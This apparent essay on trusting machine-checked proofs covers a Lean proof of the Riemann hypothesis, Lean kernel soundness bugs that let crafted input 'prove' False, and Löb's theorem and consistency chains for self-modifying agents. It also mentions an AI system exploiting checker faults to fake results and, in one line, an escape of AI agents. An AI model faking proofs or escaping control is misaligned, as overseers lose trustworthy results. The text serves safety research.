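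On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line, AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that both the statement and the proof are correct. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not rely on an extra axiom added to make it work.

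Lean's theory is very strong. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that it is consistent exactly when standard set theory is consistent with the axiom "there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals". These cardinals are infinite sizes too large to reach from below with the usual operations of set theory. If standard set theory is consistent, it cannot prove that any exist, and people can reasonably doubt that they do.

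To accept the Riemann hypothesis on the basis of the Lean proof, however, we need to believe only that Lean's theory is consistent, not that inaccessible cardinals exist. Lagarias's equivalence is an ordinary theorem that Lean's theory can also prove, so the theory proves the Π1 form of the hypothesis. If that form were false, some n would violate the inequality, and the calculation for that n would contradict the proof, so the theory would be inconsistent. The same proof also gives a derivation of the Π1 form from EA plus one axiom, the Π1 sentence stating that Lean's theory is consistent.

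If Lean proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, the truth of that Π2 sentence would follow from the 1-consistency of Lean's theory but not from its consistency alone. Werner and Carneiro's result is not enough to relate Lean's 1-consistency to that of the extended set theory, because two theories can be consistent under the same conditions and still differ on Σ1 sentences, as PA and W do. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) show in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean and the extended set theory prove exactly the same sentences of second-order arithmetic, a language that covers whole numbers and sets of whole numbers and includes all the guarantees in the table above. Lean's theory is therefore 1-consistent exactly when the extended set theory is.

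### From a proved sentence to a deployed system

A proof of Safe(p) says something about a real system only if several further conditions hold. Kang and Kim list four in all:

- The program that checks the proof accepts only genuine proofs in T.
- T is consistent.
- The formula Safe(p) says what people meant by safety.
- The mathematical model of p fits the machine that actually runs.

For a Π1 guarantee, the first two conditions are themselves Π1 statements. For a guarantee above Π1, the second condition becomes 1-consistency or something stronger, and the others stay the same. The checker is a program, so the claim that it accepts only genuine proofs is a safety guarantee about it. This guarantee is independent of T's reliability, because the checker can be correct even if T proves false sentences, and it can accept a non-proof even if all of T's theorems are true.

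#### Faults in the proof checker

In Lean, the component that checks every proof is a small program called the kernel. During the summer of 2026 its developers fixed a series of faults that allowed a crafted input to produce a "proof" of False, from which every other sentence follows. They describe the faults in their release notes:

- According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), from 22 July, Patrick Hulin found a fault with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to cheat. The fault did not affect Comparator, the tool that the developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.
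- The fault described in *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), from 28 July, did affect Comparator. The kernel failed to check some of the parameters of nested data types. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have this fault, but its discoverer, Ramana Kumar, showed that one proof could exploit it together with an unrelated fault in nanoda.
- On 10 August, *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) listed three more soundness faults, one of which could deceive Comparator unless people also used an outside checker.
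- On 14 September, *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) closed three further routes to a proof of False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found using the company's internal models. One depended on the order in which the kernel had answered earlier queries. Another let a proof extract data that the kernel should have kept out of reach, and nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too. The third made a 32-bit counter overflow, on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

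Kumar had also published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The "disproof" relied on the July fault. According to the developers' account, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they released a fix one hour after receiving a report.

These faults are no reason to doubt proofs that people write in good faith, since only deliberately constructed input triggers the September ones, for example. They matter for proofs from an untrusted source, which could include an AI system under pressure to produce a result. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit such a fault without explicit instructions.

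Using several independent checkers gives some protection, although nanoda shows that two of them can share a fault. A proof that the checker is correct gives more. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a checker called con-leche, which Anthropic's model Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche never accepts a proof of False. This guarantee has the form Safe(p), with con-leche as p.

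The theorem assumes that the set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the theorem's proof, so a fault in that kernel could in principle have made it accept a wrong proof. The compiler that turns con-leche into machine code could also have faults. To guard against compiler faults, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two compilers are very unlikely to have errors that validate the same false proof.

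The checkers were available just in time for the Riemann hypothesis proof. Sutherland compiled the proof's 175,187 files with Lean 4.33.1, which predates the release with the September fixes, so the additional checks were important. Nanoda took about 28 minutes to accept the exported proof, and a current version of con-leche took just over three. Con-ron, the official kernel and several checkers by other programmers also accepted it. The export was a plain data file, so any malicious code in the original source files could not run during these checks.

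#### A formula that says what people meant

A checker establishes that a sentence has a proof, but people have to read the sentence to know what it says. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims, warns that AI-generated Lean code is an important signal only after some tests. The Lean and Mathlib communities applied the post's four criteria, two of which concern the statement, to Alpöge's proof. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined. The communities put this definition in a file that did not depend on Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

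A safety guarantee usually has no such definition to compare with. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a program never sends data out of a machine with two network ports, but the engineer's formula for Bad mentions only one of them. The resulting Safe(p) may be true and correctly proved even though the program sends data through the other port. A more capable proof checker would not catch this mistake, because every inference in the proof is correct.

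#### A model that fits the machine

Even with the right formula, somebody has to decide which channels of the deployed system count as inputs in the model and which physical events count as the forbidden action. Kang and Kim point out that no derivation inside the theory can reveal a mistake in these decisions, and that people can find one only by comparing the model with the system. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 resulted from a mistake of this kind.

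The Riemann hypothesis has no counterpart to this condition because it isn't about a physical system. A deployed system may also face an adversary who looks for differences between the system and its model. People can reuse a trusted checker, a well-studied theory and a careful set of definitions for many proofs, but they have to compare the model with the machine again for every system they deploy.

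## Can an agent rely on a successor's proofs by assuming only consistency?

Anyone who assumes that a theory is consistent can rely on its proofs of Π1 guarantees. An AI agent that acts only on what it can prove must first prove that its successor's theory is consistent before relying on the successor's proofs in this way. By Gödel's second theorem, it cannot do so if the successor uses the agent's own theory, but it can if the successor's theory is slightly weaker. A construction from 2013 extends this to infinitely many generations without using any theory weaker than PA.

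### What the first agent has to prove

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) introduced the usual model in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, so that the same design repeats from one generation to the next.

An agent has a goal G and a theory T. It takes an action only if it finds a proof in T of "if b, then G", where b is the claim that the agent takes that action. Building a successor is one of its possible actions. The successor has the same goal and follows the same rule, but uses a theory U, which may be T.

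The first agent must prove in T that building the successor leads to G. It can read the successor's code, so it can prove

(1) if the successor takes an action b, then U proves "if b, then G".

To get from there to G, it also needs

(2) for every action b, if U proves "if b, then G", then it is true that if b, then G.

Together these imply that any action the successor takes leads to G. The agent must also prove that the successor will act, or that doing nothing is acceptable. Doing nothing is usually acceptable when the goal only forbids something.

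Condition (2) says that U is sound for sentences of a certain form. The agent needs this condition because it has to decide whether to build the successor before the successor has found any proofs. If it already had the proofs, it could check them line by line instead. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses the name "Vingean principle" for the requirement that a theory of trust between agents allow for a first agent that cannot predict what the second will do, and credits the principle to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

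### Löb's theorem

Suppose both agents use T. In 1955 Martin Löb proved that, for any theory T that contains PA,

if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and let T* be T plus the axiom "φ is false".

1. T* proves that T does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true.
2. T fails to prove φ exactly when T* is consistent, and T* can prove this equivalence. So T* proves its own consistency.
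3. By Gödel's second theorem, T* is inconsistent. Therefore T proves φ.

Let φ be "if b, then G". If T proves condition (2) about itself, then T proves φ for every action b, good or bad, and the agent may take any action.

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion in a model with expected utilities. Their agent has a default policy and a suggester, a component that proposes alternatives but is not fully trusted. The agent adopts an alternative only if it comes with a proof that it is at least as good as the default. If the agent's theory proved its own soundness, it would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, so the default would be the worst possible policy. If the theory is standard set theory, the argument for trusting the successor fails, and the agent cannot justify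 even obviously harmless changes to itself.

The difficulty arises even if the second machine never acts. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives an example in which a machine builds an assistant that only looks for proofs. The assistant reports that it has proved a sentence on which the machine may act. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly in T, but in general it cannot infer the sentence from the report. It has to fetch and check the proof, although it already knows the check will succeed.

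### Why a Π1 goal does not remove the problem

Suppose that G is a Π1 sentence and that "if b, then G" is Π1 for every action b. The first agent then only needs U to be sound for Π1 sentences. T can derive this from Con(U), so a proof of Con(U) in T is enough. But if U is T, the agent has to prove Con(T) in T, which is impossible if T is consistent.

The agent needs soundness only for sentences about its successor's possible actions, but even this requirement is usually as strong as Con(T), because a single action that the agent knows to be bad is enough to make it so. Let q be a program that performs the forbidden action at its third step, and suppose the successor runs a program only if it finds a proof in T that the program is safe. To show that the successor will not run q, the first agent must show that T does not prove Safe(q). Since T proves that Safe(q) is false, it proves Safe(q)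 exactly when it is inconsistent. "T does not prove Safe(q)" is therefore equivalent to Con(T).

A person who assumes that T is consistent can conclude that the successor never runs an unsafe program, but the agent cannot reach this conclusion because its rule allows it to use only theorems of T.

Restricting goals to Π1 sentences still helps, because the agent then needs to prove only that U is consistent, not that it is sound, and theories only slightly stronger than U can prove its consistency.

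### A weaker theory for each generation

The simplest solution is to give the successor a weaker theory. *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (2020) defines Con₁(PA) as Con(PA) and Conₙ₊₁(PA) as Con(PA + Conₙ(PA)). If the first agent uses PA + Con₂(PA), it can prove that PA + Con₁(PA) is consistent, so it can build a second agent that uses PA + Con₁(PA). The second agent can prove that PA is consistent and build a third that uses PA. The third agent cannot build another agent that uses PA, but it can build one that uses a theory PA proves consistent, such as elementary arithmetic.

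Each generation loses some safety proofs. Take the earlier search program built from Con(PA), and a similar program that searches PA + Con(PA).

| Agent | Theory | Proves that the search of PA is safe | Proves that the search of PA + Con(PA) is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)) | Yes | Yes |
| Second | PA + Con(PA) | Yes | No |
| Third | PA | No | No |

Both programs are safe, but the third agent has to refuse to run either of them.

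An agent that starts with PA + Conₙ(PA) can have n generations of successors before the theory falls below PA. Fallenstein and Soares describe the same limit for theories that prove full soundness, where an agent that starts at level seven can rewrite itself only seven times. Adding all of Con₁(PA), Con₂(PA) and so on to PA does not help much, because the agent can give its successor any level n but has to choose one, which fixes the length of the line of successors.

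Stronger axioms about PA may not help either. One could add to PA, for each sentence φ, the axiom "if PA proves φ, then φ". *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* cites a theorem of Goryachev that the resulting theory proves no Π1 sentences, and so no safety guarantees of that form, beyond those that follow from PA and the iterated consistency sentences Conₙ(PA).

Agents cannot avoid the loss by alternating between two theories. Suppose T proves Con(U) and U proves Con(T). T can verify that U proves Con(T). Since T proves Con(U), it also proves that U's Π1 theorems are true, and Con(T) is one of them. So T proves Con(T), which means T is inconsistent. Łełyk and Walsh point out that the same argument rules out longer loops.

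Relying on such a line of agents requires assuming only that the *first* theory is consistent. If it is, its theorem that the second theory is consistent must be true, because that theorem is a Π1 sentence, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. But this assumption is stronger than the consistency of PA. PA cannot prove "if PA is consistent, then so is PA + Con(PA)", because PA + Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency. The corresponding implication is false for some other theories, such as W from the previous section, which is PA plus "PA is inconsistent". W is consistent, but W + Con(W) is not, because W contains PA and proves that PA is inconsistent. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) notes that adding consistency statements repeatedly requires a 1-consistent starting theory. Each added statement is then a true Π1 sentence.

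### Fallenstein's infinite chain

Fallenstein's note describes joint work with Paul Christiano from a workshop in December 2013. It defines an infinite sequence of theories, one for each generation. With ZFC for standard set theory,

T(n) is PA plus the axiom "if n does not code a ZFC proof of a contradiction, then T(n+1) is consistent".

The definition of each theory refers to the next theory, but the definitions are not circular. A single program can take any n and list the axioms of T(n). Standard methods of self-reference let this program contain its own code, so it can write down a sentence about what it would list for n + 1 without first working out the later theories.

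Assume that ZFC is consistent, so no number codes a ZFC proof of a contradiction. Whether a particular number codes such a proof is decidable, so PA proves, for example, that 5 does not. T(5) therefore proves that T(6) is consistent, using this fact and its extra axiom. The same argument works for every n, so each theory in the chain proves the next one consistent.

The theories might still all be inconsistent, in which case their proofs would be worthless. Fallenstein rules this out as follows.

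1. Reason inside ZFC and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let N be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction.
2. The extra axiom of T(N) begins with a false condition, which PA can refute, so T(N) proves the same theorems as PA.
3. T(N−1) is then equivalent to PA + Con(PA), T(N−2) to PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on down to T(0). ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent.
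4. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T(0) is consistent", and therefore also "if T(0) is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
5. Now leave ZFC and suppose that T(0) really is inconsistent. This is a true Σ1 sentence, so ZFC proves it. By step 4, ZFC then proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

Therefore, if ZFC is consistent, so is T(0). T(0) proves the Π1 sentence Con(T(1)), which must then be true, and the same argument shows that every later theory is consistent. All the theories are then sound, given that PA is, because the only axiom T(n) adds to PA is an implication whose conclusion, "T(n+1) is consistent", is true.

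Step 3 also explains how the chain avoids the problem of the three generations. If ZFC had a contradiction with code N, the chain would be an ordinary descent that reached PA at generation N. PA can rule out any particular N but cannot prove that no such N exists. If ZFC is consistent, the descent never reaches PA.

The theories do become weaker with each generation. T(n) proves everything that T(n+1) proves, because the extra axiom of T(n+1) is a Π1 sentence and T(n) proves that all Π1 theorems of T(n+1) are true. T(n) also proves Con(T(n+1)), which T(n+1) does not. So in each generation there is a safe program that the agent can prove safe and its successor cannot. But the loss is limited. Every theory contains PA, and the theories' proof-theoretic ordinals, which are infinite numbers that logicians use to measure a theory's strength, eventually become constant. This is because they never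 rise along the chain, and ordinals cannot fall infinitely often. Fallenstein conjectures that they equal the ordinal of PA throughout.

Fallenstein gives a variant that does not rely on set theory, in which the condition in the axiom is "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in T(0)". Its theories are all consistent if PA stays consistent no matter how many times one adds the consistency statement of the theory reached so far.

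### Which goals the chain supports

The first agent uses the theory T(0), its successor uses T(1), and so on. Each agent can prove that its successor's theory is sound for Π1 sentences, so it can rely on the successor's proofs of "if b, then G" as long as this is always a Π1 sentence.

Fallenstein requires G to be Π1 and b to have only bounded quantifiers. For example, b could be "the agent sends command 17 at step 400". If G is "every t passes D", then "if b, then G" is equivalent to the Π1 sentence "for every t, if b, then t passes D".

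The condition on b can be relaxed to allow Σ1 statements, such as "the agent sends command 17 at some step". The sentence "if the agent sends command 17 at some step, then G" is still Π1, because it means "for every step s and every t, if the agent sends command 17 at s, then t passes D". A Π1 statement such as "the agent leaves the safeguard on forever" does not work, because "if the agent leaves the safeguard on forever, then G" is in general not Π1, and consistency does not guarantee that such a theorem is true.

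Fallenstein's goal "do not destroy the world" qualifies if, for example, the world is computable and only a bounded amount of computation can happen before time t. Under these assumptions, an agent with T(0) can build a successor, prove that doing so will not destroy the world, and leave the successor free to choose actions the first agent never thought of. An agent that does nothing may also meet this goal, so agents in the chain have reason to trust their successors to be cautious, but not to expect anything useful from them.

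### No proof for all generations at once

For each n, T(n) proves that T(n+1) is consistent. PA can verify any one of these facts by checking the proof, but it does not prove the general statement

for every n, T(n) proves Con(T(n+1)).

The obvious proof would use the fact that no n codes a ZFC proof of a contradiction. That is Con(ZFC), which PA does not prove. No cleverer choice of axioms would get around this, by a theorem of Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay that answers a question of Haim Gaifman. As Łełyk and Walsh state it, the theorem has two parts:

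- A program can list an infinite sequence of sound theories, all containing PA, each of which proves the next one consistent.
- No program can list such a sequence of consistent theories if PA also proves the general statement for that sequence.

Fallenstein's chain is an example of the first part. The second part follows from Löb's theorem when PA also proves that every theory in the sequence contains PA, as it does for this chain. Suppose PA proves the general statement, and let D be the sentence "every theory in the sequence is inconsistent".

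1. Reason in PA and suppose that PA proves D. Every T(n) contains PA, so it also proves D, and hence that T(n+1) is inconsistent. By the general statement, T(n) proves that T(n+1) is consistent. So T(n) is inconsistent, for every n, which is what D says.
2. PA therefore proves "if PA proves D, then D". By Löb's theorem, PA proves D.
3. T(0) then proves that T(1) is inconsistent. It also proves that T(1) is consistent, because the Σ1 theorems of PA are true. So T(0) is inconsistent.

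Gödel's second theorem for theories that contain PA is the special case in which every theory in the sequence is the same.

The safety guarantee is just as strong without the general proof. The first agent's goal covers everything that follows from building the successor, including what later generations do. The successor will build a third agent only if T(1) proves that this leads to G, and the first agent knows that the Π1 theorems of T(1) are true. So a proof about the next generation is enough. PA cannot prove that every later agent will be able to justify a successor of its own. If one could not, the sequence of agents would end there without doing any harm. A person who assumes that ZFC is consistent can prove that the sequence will not end this way.

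A more serious doubt is whether anyone would choose such theories. Łełyk and Walsh note that known sequences of this kind generally depend on self-reference or other ad hoc tricks, and that it may be impossible to build one from natural theories alone. An agent in Fallenstein's chain has an axiom about ZFC that is unrelated to its task and exists only to make the chain work.

### Changing the rule for acting

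Other proposals change the rule that decides when an agent may act, and either keep the theory as it is or extend it. The simplest change is to let a proof of "T proves A" permit any action that a proof of A would permit. A machine with this rule could act on its assistant's report.

Weaver gives two cases where this is not enough. An agent may be able to prove "A is true or T proves A" without being able to prove either half. It may also be able to prove "for every n, T proves A(n)" but not "for every n, A(n)". For example, let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T proves that it proves every instance, because if n does not code such a proof, a mechanical check confirms this, and if n does, T is inconsistent and proves everything. But "for every n, A(n)" is Con(T), which T does not prove if it is consistent.

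Weaver's solution adds a predicate, "is assertible", which applies to sentences that have a perfect rational justification. Its axioms include capture, "if A, then A is assertible", but not the converse, which would lead to a contradiction through the sentence L, "L is not assertible". If L is true, it is not assertible, but by capture it is assertible, so L is false. With the converse, no false sentence would be assertible, so L would not be assertible, which would make L true. Weaver also has to give up the assumption that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

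The extended theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible, because its axioms are assertible and its rules of inference preserve assertibility. Weaver then adds the *box rule*, under which "A is assertible" permits any action that A permits. If an agent knows that its assistant has proved A, the agent can infer that A is assertible and may take the action. The rule also handles both harder cases.

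But the box rule requires more than a consistent theory, so it gives up the main advantage of Π1 goals. Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, the extended theory never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. His counterexample for theories that are merely consistent is W, which proves that PA is inconsistent. The extension of W therefore proves that its own theorems include 0 = 1, and hence that 0 = 1 is assertible. Since 0 = 1 implies everything, the extension also proves that "q is safe" is assertible for every program q. An agent that uses W never runs an unsafe program if it demands an actual proof of Safe(q), but the box rule allows it to run any program.

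Weaver considers the problem much harder when the successor acts by itself. One option is to let the successor only prove theorems, or to restrict which parts of its own code an agent may rewrite. Weaver's other option uses numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each 1 larger than the next. The first agent may act if it proves that its action makes G assertible κ₁ times over ("it is assertible that it is assertible that ... G"), its successor must prove the same with κ₂ in place of κ₁, and so on. No contradiction follows, because any single proof uses only finitely many of these numbers, and whole numbers can meet the conditions on those if κ₁ is large enough. But no ordinary whole numbers satisfy all the conditions, because whole numbers cannot decrease forever. Weaver calls this solution nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as currently posed, has a standard one. For Π1 goals, however, Fallenstein's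 sound theories provide a standard solution.

Weaver's later paper, *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (2025), adds a truth predicate that applies to sentences containing it, and proves the combined system consistent. It includes a third predicate, for meaningfulness, because sentences about their own truth do not always have a clear meaning.

### Trust as a belief about the logic

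Some people deny that Löb's theorem creates an obstacle. They argue that no agent can prove that its own reasoning is sound, but every agent assumes it is when acting on its conclusions. This assumption is about how the logic relates to the world, so it does not have to be a theorem of the logic. It also applies to proofs from any source, so an agent that relies on its own proofs in T can also rely on its successor's proofs in T.

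Critics accept this for proofs the agent already has, but object that the agent must decide whether to build a successor before the successor's proofs exist. To base that decision on a belief, the agent needs a rule for how the belief affects the decision. If the belief becomes an axiom, the agent works in a stronger theory, T plus "T is sound". It can then trust successors that use T but not those that use the stronger theory, so each generation must use a weaker theory than the last. If the belief does not become an axiom and the rule stays the same, the agent still cannot build the successor.

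For Π1 goals, the belief in question is just Con(T), and the designers can act on it themselves. Suppose the only dangerous thing an agent can do is to run other programs. The designers could let it run a program q in two cases:

- The agent's proof checker accepts a proof in PA of Safe(q), where safety covers whatever q runs in turn.
- q is an agent with the same rule and the same checker, and differs only in how it searches for proofs.

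If PA is consistent and the checker is correct, no agent in the resulting line ever causes the forbidden action. Every program in the line is either another agent with this rule or a program with a valid safety proof. The agents never prove or use the consistency of PA. Only the designers rely on it, when they decide to include the second case.

Fallenstein and Soares's design would suit this rule because it already separates the suggester from the proof checker. The rule allows successors that are much better at finding proofs. However, an agent can adopt a better checker or a different theory only if it can prove the result safe in PA, and the original obstacle remains for such changes.

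### Agents that maximise expected utility

An agent that acts on probabilities does not need a proof before it acts. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues build on this and ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would choose not to modify its own decision-making, even though it could.

Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, meaning a response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that the agent's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Any policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good alternative with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification,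 so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in a single calculation, so no decision relies on another.

In the other version, the agent chooses each response separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, suppose somebody asks an agent twice to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the first choice before the second, and tells it each time which attempt this is. The agent receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it believes it will probably press red the other time, it presses red. Such an agent could gain by modifying itself, so any theorem has to assume that such problems do not arise.

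Demski and colleagues' main result concerns this second version. The agent need not know what it will do later, only that its later choices will come from the same procedure. The theorem covers only self-modifications that change a single response. It also assumes that the agent values its unknown future choice at least as highly as the best available option. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. They present their proofs as sketches. A realistic version would have to cover agents that are uncertain about the results of their own computations, and they offer only conjectures about such agents.

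Even a complete theorem of this type would not replace the assumption of consistency. It would show that the agent does not want to change its design, given its own probabilities and utility function. An agent with mistaken beliefs about an unsafe program could satisfy every assumption, keep its design, and run the program. By contrast, if a consistent theory proves Safe(q), then q is safe whatever the agent believes.

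## Can successors be trusted with goals above Π1?

A successor that does nothing usually meets the goal of never performing a forbidden action, but it fails the goal of pressing a button. In an infinite line of agents, each may leave the pressing to the next, so none ever does it. The argument that lets such a line hand down Π1 goals also works for Π2 goals, but not for Π3 goals.

### The procrastination paradox

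Suppose there is one agent for each time step 0, 1, 2 and so on, and they share the goal that at least one of them presses a button. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. This rule looks safe because an agent does nothing only when it has a proof that a later agent will press the button.

Now suppose that each agent can prove that the next agent's theory is sound. Agent 0 reasons that agent 1 will either press the button or find a proof that a later agent will. In the second case the proof is correct, so a later agent will press it. Either way, somebody after agent 0 presses the button, so agent 0 does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way about its successor, so nobody presses the button, even though every agent has a proof that somebody will.

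This is the *procrastination paradox*, which Fallenstein and Soares present as the opposite of the difficulty with Löb's theorem. In their model, a naive design that avoids that difficulty can put off an important task forever.

The paradox requires an infinite sequence of agents. If there is a last agent, it has no successor to leave the button to, so it presses it. This happens, for example, when the agents use the theories PA + Conₙ(PA) in descending order of n and end with PA.

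Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the problem. If every agent is certain that a later one will press, each expects the full benefit whether or not it presses, and these beliefs are consistent with one another. An agent that values an early press more than a late one would press at once, but not every goal is worth less when achieved later.

### Why the theories in such a chain are unsound

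Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* presents a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about infinite chains T(0), T(1), T(2), ... of theories. If each theory contains PA and proves that the next is sound, then the theories have only nonstandard models, which contain elements besides the ordinary whole numbers. So each theory proves something false about the whole numbers.

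Arithmetic cannot define truth for all its sentences at once, so "T(n) proves that T(n+1) is sound" means that T(n) proves every sentence of the form "for every x, if T(n+1) proves φ(x), then φ(x)".

A variant of the button game gives a short proof, provided that a program can list the theories. In the original game an agent must decide at its own time step and may miss a proof that takes too long to find. In the variant there are no deadlines. Each agent has its own button, holds it down from the start, and searches through the proofs in its theory. Agent n lets go for good if it finds a proof in T(n) of the sentence

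L(n): some agent later than n holds its button down forever.

1. Reason in T(n). If agent n+1 holds its button down forever, L(n) is true. If it lets go, it has found a proof of L(n+1) in T(n+1). Since T(n+1) is sound, L(n+1) is true, and therefore so is L(n).
2. So T(n) proves L(n), and this holds for every n.
3. Every agent therefore finds its proof sooner or later and lets go. So every L(n) is false, although T(n) proves it.

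L(n) is the sentence "there exists an m > n such that, for every t, agent m is still holding its button at step t", so it is Σ2. Step 1 uses the soundness of T(n+1) only for the Σ2 sentence L(n+1), so the proof gives a stronger result than the original theorem. Even if each theory proves only that the next is sound for Σ2 sentences, every theory in the chain proves a false Σ2 sentence. Soundness for Σ2 sentences is equivalent to 2-consistency, so no program can list an infinite chain of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent.

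### Consistent chains of unsound theories

Chains in which each theory proves the next sound can still exist if the theories may be false. The simplest attempt lets T(n) be PA plus the axioms "T(n+1) is sound", with no further condition. *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined*, Stiennon's note on work by Will Sawin and Fallenstein, shows that these theories are all inconsistent. A chain of inconsistent theories fits the definition, because if T(n+1) proves every sentence, then the axioms "whatever T(n+1) proves is true" add every sentence to PA, which makes T(n) inconsistent too. By Löb's theorem, any two chains that provably fit the definition are equivalent, so every such chain consists of inconsistent theories.

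Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described a chain that avoids this outcome. Each of its theories proves that the next is sound, and all of them are consistent if ZFC is, but they are unsound, as the theorem requires. Albert Visser had published a related construction in 1988. Łełyk and Walsh give a version of it, which looks like this when PA is the base theory:

R(n) is PA plus the axioms "R(n+1) is sound" if no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in set theory. Otherwise, R(n) is just PA.

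If set theory is consistent, so are all these theories, by the same argument as for Fallenstein's chain.

Łełyk and Walsh point out that Visser's theories are not 1-consistent. Every R(n) proves the false Σ1 sentence "set theory is inconsistent". To see this, let Q(n) be R(n) plus the axiom "set theory is consistent".

1. PA proves that, for every n, Q(n) proves Q(n+1) consistent. There are two cases. If no number up to n codes a contradiction in set theory, then R(n) includes the axioms stating that R(n+1) is sound. A sound theory remains consistent when we add a true sentence to it, and Q(n) proves that set theory is consistent, so it proves that Q(n+1) is consistent. If some number up to n does code a contradiction, then Q(n) has a false axiom that PA can refute, so Q(n) proves everything.
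2. By the theorem of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay, PA cannot prove such a general statement about a chain of consistent theories. The proof of that theorem shows that the first theory is inconsistent, and it applies equally to the chain that starts at Q(n). So every Q(n) is inconsistent.
3. R(n) therefore refutes "set theory is consistent".

So each R(n) proves that the chain comes down to PA at some generation, although it never does.

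Agents with these theories are still safe, because a consistent theory proves no false Π1 sentence. But they can fail the original button goal, which is only a Σ1 sentence. Suppose agent n checks all proofs in R(n) of up to n + C symbols, for some constant C, and presses the button unless one of them shows that a later agent will. The axioms of R(n) already include the soundness of R(n+1), so the proof that a later agent presses the button is short, and its length grows only with the number of digits in n. If C is large enough, every agent finds this proof within its limit and nobody presses the button.

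### A chain that works for 1-consistency

Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection Ranks and Ordinal Analysis*, construct a computable infinite chain of 1-consistent theories in which each theory proves that the next is 1-consistent. They also prove that no program can list such a chain for 2-consistency, so 1-consistency is the highest level at which a computable chain exists.

The following example of the first kind changes two phrases in Fallenstein's definition and is close to a construction by Łełyk and Walsh:

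S(n) is PA plus the axiom "if n does not code a ZFC proof of a false Σ1 sentence, then S(n+1) is 1-consistent".

Assume that ZFC is 1-consistent, so that all its Σ1 theorems are true. Then S(n) proves the condition in its axiom. If n does not code a ZFC proof of a Σ1 sentence, a mechanical check confirms this. If n codes a proof of "there exists an a such that D(a)", that sentence is true, so PA can prove it by verifying D(a) for a suitable a. S(n) therefore proves that S(n+1) is 1-consistent.

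It remains to show that the theories really are 1-consistent.

1. Reason in ZFC and suppose that ZFC proves a false Σ1 sentence. Let N be the smallest number that codes such a proof. The extra axiom of S(N) begins with a false condition, so it is true, and S(N) is sound. In particular, S(N) is 1-consistent, so the extra axiom of S(N−1) is true as well. Continuing in this way, we find that S(0) is sound and therefore 1-consistent.
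2. So ZFC proves "if S(0) is not 1-consistent, then ZFC is 1-consistent".
3. Now leave ZFC and suppose that S(0) is not 1-consistent. Then some true Π1 sentence B contradicts it. ZFC + B can prove that B contradicts S(0), so by step 2 it proves that ZFC is 1-consistent. It also proves B, so it proves that ZFC + B is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC + B is inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption that ZFC is 1-consistent.
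4. So S(0) is 1-consistent, and its Π2 theorems are true. One of them is "S(1) is 1-consistent". The same reasoning then applies to S(1), S(2) and so on.

All the theories S(n) are also sound, because the conclusion of each extra axiom is true.

Pakhomov and Walsh's own chain works differently. It starts from elementary arithmetic (EA) instead of PA, and in place of ZFC it uses IΣ2, the part of PA that allows induction only for formulas up to level 2. The extra axiom of theory n has two parts:

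- IΣ2 proves a false Σ1 sentence, and the proof has some code p.
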